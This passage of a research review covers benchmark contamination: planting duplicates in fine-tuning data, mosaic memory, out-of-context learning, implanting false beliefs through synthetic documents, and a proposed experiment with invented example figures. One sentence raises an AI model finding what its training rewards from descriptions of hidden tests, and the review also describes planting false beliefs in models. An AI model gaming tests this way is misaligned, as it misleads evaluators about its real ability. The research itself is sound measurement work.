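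They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples each. In the clean condition, all 10,000 came from Olmo 3's ordinary fine-tuning data. The other two conditions replaced 500 of these examples with duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each mystery. One condition used semantic duplicates and the other used exact copies. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data. Guessing would give 50%.

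| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Untrained | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Untrained | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Untrained | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

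Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on untrained mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. Accuracy on the trained half rose by 13 to 17 points.

After training on copies, by contrast, the two Qwen models answered almost every trained mystery correctly and did far better on these than on the untrained half. This gap is the clearest sign in these experiments of a model using memorised answers. It did not appear in the first MuSR experiment, perhaps because LoRA leaves most of the model unchanged and so limits how much it can memorise.

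The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on the untrained half and the model with semantic duplicates scored 56.5%. The 11.4-point gap appeared later, partly because the clean model fell to 51.0%, close to guessing. The significance tests compare answers to the same questions, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. A six-point change between the fifth and tenth passes suggests that this variation could be considerable.

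The Qwen results are more consistent, and for both models the gap was already significant after five passes. Alibaba has not published the models' training data, and it may have included MuSR. That would affect the clean and contaminated versions alike, because both start from the same model. The contaminated Qwen3 also improved slightly on TrueDetective, so its gain may not have been entirely shallow.

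The dose of duplicates was probably unrealistic. Each test item had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, so duplicates of all 125 items made up 5% of the training data. Over ten passes, the model was trained on each mystery 40 times, counting both different versions and repeats.

The estimate may also be too high. MBPP has several hundred exercises, and at this rate their duplicates would fill more than a tenth of the training data unless many texts duplicated several exercises at once. Some texts probably do, because the exercises are so basic, but a text would not duplicate several long murder mysteries like MuSR's. The experiment therefore shows that a modest share of benchmark-like material can raise scores on untrained items, but not that this has happened with MuSR.

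### Mosaic memory

Planted text may affect what a model remembers as well as its accuracy. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured whether altered versions of a text help a model remember the original. They call this "mosaic memory" because the model assembles its memory of a text from overlapping pieces.

The researchers had Llama 2 generate 200 passages of 100 tokens and chose about half of them at random for planting. They inserted each chosen passage into a public-domain book, once unchanged and nine times in altered form. After training a model on the books, they tested how well the probabilities it assigned to the original passages separated the planted ones from the rest. They compared this result with the result of planting exact copies to calculate a value ρ for each kind of alteration. When ρ = 1, an altered version adds as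 much to the model's memory of the original as an exact copy does, and when ρ = 0, it adds nothing.

In GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, versions of the passage with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced had a ρ of 0.65, so two of them had more effect than one exact copy. Versions with half the tokens replaced had a ρ of 0.19. Three other models gave similar results. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens gave a ρ of 0.83, so the model could largely ignore the inserted tokens.

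To test whether meaning or wording mattered more, Shilov and colleagues replaced tokens with either words that fitted the context or random ones. They also had three language models paraphrase the passages.

| Altered version | Tokens shared with the original | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible words | About 90 | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | About 90 | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with plausible words | About 85 | 0.52 |
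| 15 tokens replaced at random | About 85 | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | About 80 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 73 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 56 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 37 | 0.13 |

A passage with 15 random words in it makes little sense, but training on it strengthened the model's memory of the original more than training on any of the paraphrases did. Among the paraphrases, ρ rose with the number of shared tokens. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this memorisation is mainly "syntactic rather than semantic". The first version of the paper, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), suggested that coherent meaning improves memorisation. The current version also finds this effect but shows that it is small.

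The evidence for the effect of shared wording is strong, but the experiments isolate the effect of meaning less well. A word can fit the context and still change what a sentence says, as when "Tuesday" replaces "Monday", so the comparison with random words partly measures fluency. A paraphrase that shares more tokens may also preserve more of the meaning. The largest model had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

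### Remembering a text and answering a question

Shilov and colleagues found that training on paraphrases adds little to memorisation, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on rewritten mysteries can raise a score as much as training on copies. The results are compatible because the first experiment measured memorisation and the second measured performance. After training on a rewritten mystery, a model may be better at identifying the murderer without assigning the original wording a higher probability. Magar and Schwartz similarly distinguished memorisation from exploitation.

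When a model lacks the skill to solve a problem, its accuracy depends on its memory of the text. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their small models on MATH problems with new wording or new numbers, and even models that had seen hundreds of copies of the test scored close to zero on these versions. Making the models choose their words more randomly also hurt the heavily contaminated ones most. Some of their scores fell to a fortieth, while those of models with little contamination fell by about half. One wrong word can ruin a recited solution, because the model can't work out the answer another way as it could if it understood the problem.

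A reworded item can also teach a model the answer to one particular question. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They fine-tuned LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on paraphrased questions from two benchmarks. They then altered the pictures so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed limit sign. The table shows accuracy before fine-tuning and after three passes with LoRA.

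| Benchmark | Original pictures, before | Original pictures, after | Altered pictures, before | Altered pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 52% | 59% | 56% | 39% |
| MMStar | 38% | 62% | 69% | 41% |

Before the fine-tuning, the model did better on the altered questions than on the originals, so they were no harder. Afterwards it did much worse on them, which suggests that it often gave the old answer without checking the picture. A general improvement at such questions should have raised both scores. But only the questions were paraphrased, and the model could have recognised the pictures, so the experiment partly tests exact copies.

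The amount of exposure mattered here too. When Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained for a single pass, the model scored no higher than the clean model on the original questions (51.8% against 52.1%), but six points lower on the altered pictures. With 440 questions, some of that six-point difference could be chance, but it may mean that exposure can have a detectable effect without inflating the benchmark score.

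Mosaic memory makes the distinction between exact and inexact copies of a table less sharp. A copy of Adult without the census weight, such as Inria's, still shares most of each line's text with the original, so training on it should strengthen a model's memory of the original line almost as much as an exact copy would. A paraphrase of the same record in ordinary English shares far less of that text, so it should do much less to help the model recite the line.

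## Experiments that train on descriptions alone

The planting experiments so far used test items, rewordings of them or similar problems. None tested whether an article that discusses a dataset but includes none of its records can change a model's answers.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) defines "guideline contamination" as training on the instructions given to a dataset's annotators. These instructions are often public even when the dataset itself requires a licence. The paper states that a model that has seen them has an advantage, but does not test this.

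### The steps from a description to an answer

Suppose a tutorial says that few women in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000. For this sentence to change a prediction about one woman, four steps have to succeed:

1. Learning: the model stores the statement during training.
2. Recognition: when the model sees the record, it identifies the dataset from its name or its columns.
3. Retrieval: the model recalls the statement, although the prompt does not contain it.
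4. Application: the model uses the statement to predict this woman's income.

A model that has learned details of a dataset does not necessarily make better predictions with them. For example, GPT-4 had learned the column names of the FICO dataset, but it predicted no better with those names than with new ones.

### Learning a task from its description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. According to its description, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots' replies. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot would.

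The researchers describe the situation they simulated as a version of train-test contamination. One of their examples is a paper that discusses a labelled dataset without quoting any of it. Using facts from the paper to guess an item's label would be semantic contamination in the original sense.

Training GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description had almost no effect. The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, accuracy rose to 17%. Some training sets also included worked examples from three other chatbots, but the rewordings also helped without these examples.

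Given enough training data, even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked, but they were much worse at acting on them. The best model scored just 9% when the prompt gave only the name of the company that made the chatbot, which required the model to combine two documents. A test prompt that shows Adult's columns without its name poses a similar problem, because the model must connect the columns to the dataset and the dataset to the statement.

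These figures may understate what current models can do. GPT-3 is long out of date, and the experiment did not let the models reason in writing, which makes the task easier because a model can write "this looks like the Adult dataset" before it answers.

Further training can also increase a description's effect. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with reinforcement learning, giving it up to one point for a positive film review and ten points for replying in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 training steps, a model that had trained on the description of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time, while a model without that earlier training never discovered the bonus. Descriptions of a benchmark's hidden tests could similarly help a model find what its training rewards, which is one possible explanation for how Kimi K3.1 Pro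 could state hidden rules.

### Knowledge that works in one direction

A model that can list a dataset's columns may still fail to recognise the dataset from them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on 30 invented facts about people, each in 30 wordings that kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the description from the name 50.0% of the time and the name from the description 0.0% of the time.

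Training on instructions produced the same pattern. Llama models trained on instructions to answer a particular question with a particular answer were right more than 80% of the time. When the instructions put the answer before the question, the models were right less than 7% of the time. The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so the models can make the reverse inference but do not make it from facts learned in training.

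Documentation usually names a dataset first and then lists its columns. Asking a model to list Adult's columns follows that order, so it is an easier test than asking it to recognise Adult from the column name "fnlwgt". Adult probably appears on enough pages, in enough different orders, for this to matter little, but it could matter more for a dataset with only one or two published descriptions.

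The order also changes what the pattern means. The example from Silvestri and colleagues describes Adult's high earners as often being men in technology jobs. The benchmark task is the reverse, predicting income from sex and job. Even a person could not do this from that sentence alone. If 60 of 100 high earners were men in technology, but the dataset contained 600 such men, only 10% of them would be high earners.

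Other work suggests that the difficulty is not absolute. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, but that training on reversed text as well reduces it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated earlier in training to make inferences about examples. Recognising a described dataset from its records would require a similar ability.

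### General statements against examples

In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) ran the experiment closest to training on a summary of a dataset. They trained models on short profiles of invented teachers. In one version, about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women. The training data also contained general statements about countries with no profiles, such as that almost all the teachers in a certain European country were women. The models then had to write a profile of a teacher from that country.

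Meinke and Evans measured how far the statements moved the model in the direction they described:

effect = *s* × [log(*p*₁(woman) / *p*₁(man)) − log(*p*₀(woman) / *p*₀(man))].

Here *p*₁ is the probability after training on both profiles and statements, and *p*₀ is the probability after training on profiles alone. The sign *s* is +1 if the statement says that most teachers are women and −1 if it says that most are men.

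The effect was 0.18 to 0.52 for four sizes of GPT-3, and 1.46 and 0.99 for two sizes of Llama 2. If a model started with a 20% chance of writing about a woman, these shifts would raise that chance to 23–30% for GPT-3, and to 52% and 40% for the two Llama 2 models. A model whose output fully matched the statements would write about a woman roughly 90% of the time.

This is direct evidence that a general statement can change predictions about individual cases. Matching words cannot fully explain the effect, because a weaker one remained when the prompt named the country's capital instead of the country. But the statements had less influence than the examples. A web page that shows records from the Adult dataset above a summary of them might likewise affect a model mainly through the records.

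Recognition was also easy in this experiment because the prompt named the country. The result is evidence that a model can retrieve and apply what it learned, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would identify an unnamed dataset.

### How much text it takes

Later experiments got stronger effects by using many varied documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assumed a false fact, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the false fact also affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

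The model usually learned the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Variety among the documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions about a fact, but it greatly improved the model's ability to use the fact in other tasks. This fits the earlier finding that recall is easier than application. Asking a model about the Adult dataset is therefore a poor way to tell whether its knowledge of the dataset affects its predictions.

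Clear and consistent statements of the fact helped, while citing credible people or institutions in the documents made little difference. Coverage of a widely used dataset suits this kind of learning, because papers, tutorials and forum posts repeat the same findings in different words. Xu and colleagues' hypothetical case, in which a model learns the share of neutral labels in ArSen from a single sentence, looks less likely, because 300 identical copies of a description had almost no effect on GPT-3.

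The number of documents does not apply directly to pretraining, where the descriptions would be spread among trillions of other tokens. Slocum and colleagues also judged whether the model's written answers were consistent with the fact, which differs from measuring accuracy on thousands of records that follow a pattern only on average.

### Records can teach a summary

A model can learn the information a description would contain without being trained on one. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five cities whose names were replaced with labels such as "City 50337". The model named the right city 56% of the time, although no training text identified any of the five.

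They also trained models on individual tosses of a biased coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but those of 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models were accurate enough to identify the right coin.

GPT-4 could therefore have learned the statistical relations between Adult's columns from copies of the rows alone, so its ability to reproduce those relations is not evidence that it was trained on descriptions.

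The experiment also limits what one can conclude from the reversal curse. Models that learned simple functions from input-output pairs could work out an input from an output, although they had trained only in the other direction. A pattern learned from thousands of records may be easier to use in reverse than a single stated fact.

### The missing test

All of these experiments used chatbots, teachers, cakes or cities. Searches of the literature found no study that trains a model only on summaries or documentation of a benchmark and then measures its score. That is the missing test of semantic contamination in its original sense. (The disguised Kaggle competitions came close to the question, but their developers could not control what the model had seen.)

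*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) is the closest experiment on a benchmark. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, each of which gives the model a key and four possible values. Only an invented private register determines which value is right. Singh trained one copy of a model on the register's entries for half of the tasks and another copy on the entries for the other half. He could then compare the two copies on the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the result.

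Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and accuracy still rose when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) or renamed their columns and fields (2.8 to 5.6 points). But these gains came from answers to individual items, and half of the training examples were the test questions. The experiment shows that a model can use a stored answer when a question is reworded. It does not show that a model can apply a summary.

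In the revised version of their paper, Silvestri and colleagues propose continuing a model's pretraining on tables from invented datasets or from datasets released after its cutoff. They want to use such models to check how often their multiple-choice test is right. Training only on the tables would test exposure to copies, but the same set-up could test exposure to descriptions if some models were trained on articles about the tables instead.

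### A four-condition experiment

Such a test needs an invented table, because models can often classify rows of real tables without training on them. *TabLLM* (2022) attributes this to the information in column names and values. The invented table should have readable columns but a pattern nobody could guess.

A hypothetical dataset called Tarnholt describes 2,000 clay vessels. Each record gives a random tag number, glaze colour, kiln, height and number of handles, and the task is to predict whether the vessel cracked. Half of the vessels are grey and half are blue. 80% of the grey ones cracked, compared with 20% of the blue ones. Researchers would train copies of the same model on four kinds of text and leave the same 1,000 records out of all four.

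| Condition | Training text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 rows of the file | 40817, grey, north, 23, 2, yes |
| Paraphrased records | The same vessels in ordinary sentences, in a different order | The grey vessel tagged 40817 came from the north kiln, stood 23 cm tall, had two handles and cracked. |
| Summary | Articles and tutorials that mention no individual vessel | About four in five grey vessels in Tarnholt cracked, against one in five blue ones. |
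| Nothing | Ordinary text only | None |

A second dataset, Ostrevik, would have the same columns but the reverse pattern, with most of the blue vessels cracking. None of the models would train on it. Half of the training runs should use Ostrevik as the planted table and Tarnholt as the unseen one, to cancel out any preference a model might already have for one colour.

The summaries need variety. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a suitable method, which takes 11 key facts, lists 75 types of document for each fact, and lists 40 ideas for each type. This gives 33,000 outlines, and a language model turns each into one or more documents. For a single pattern, 10,000 documents would be a reasonable start. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used that number for each of 25 models, with one fact per model. All four conditions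 should have the same amount of total training, with ordinary text making up the difference. The researchers should also vary the amount of planted text.

The figures in the table below are invented to illustrate what different mechanisms might produce. "Exceptions" are the 200 vessels among the 1,000 training records that break the pattern, such as grey vessels that stayed intact.

| Training text | What the model does | Rows recited | Training records | Exceptions | Held-out records | Reversed table |
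|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guesses | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Records | Stores the rows only | 60% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Records | Stores the rows and learns the pattern | 60% | 97% | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| Paraphrased records | Stores facts about each vessel | 0% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Summary | Learns the pattern but does not apply it | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Summary | Applies the pattern to this dataset only | 0% | 75% | 8% | 75% | 50% |
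| Summary | Applies the pattern to any similar table | 0% | 75% | 8% | 75% | 25% |

The exceptions most clearly distinguish memory from use of a general rule. A model that remembers the vessels gets the exceptions right, while one that relies on the summary gets nearly all of them wrong. The held-out records show whether a model trained on copies or paraphrases has also learned the pattern.

The best evidence for semantic contamination would be a summary-trained model that scores 75% on held-out Tarnholt records and 50% on Ostrevik. Its Tarnholt score would overstate how well it predicts cracks in a table that its training data didn't describe. A score of 25% on Ostrevik would mean that the model had learned a general belief about grey glaze, which could make its predictions worse on new data. This is plausible because Slocum and colleagues found that, without precautions, their models mentioned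 the planted fact when answering unrelated questions.

If the summary-trained model stayed at 50%, further questions could locate the step that failed. To test learning, the researchers could ask the model what share of grey vessels in Tarnholt cracked. To test recognition, they could show it some records and ask which dataset they come from. Comparing predictions with and without the dataset's name in the prompt would show how much the predictions depended on recognition. The researchers could also train one group of models on sentences that give the glaze first and another on sentences that start with the cracked vessels, to see whether order matters for a pattern as it does for a single fact.

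The main test should use no solved examples, because twenty of them could reveal the pattern to any of the models. A second run with examples would be closer to how Bordt and colleagues tested the Adult dataset. On Ostrevik, it would also show whether a model keeps following the summary when the prompt contains evidence against it.

One pair of tables would not be enough. With 1,000 held-out records, the standard error of a score near 50% is only about 1.6 points, but every record tests the same learned statement, so a lucky training run could make the effect look far more reliable than it is. It would be better to repeat the experiment with perhaps twenty pairs of tables, each with a different pattern. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents. At that rate, 10,000 documents for each of twenty patterns would cost about $400, excluding model training.
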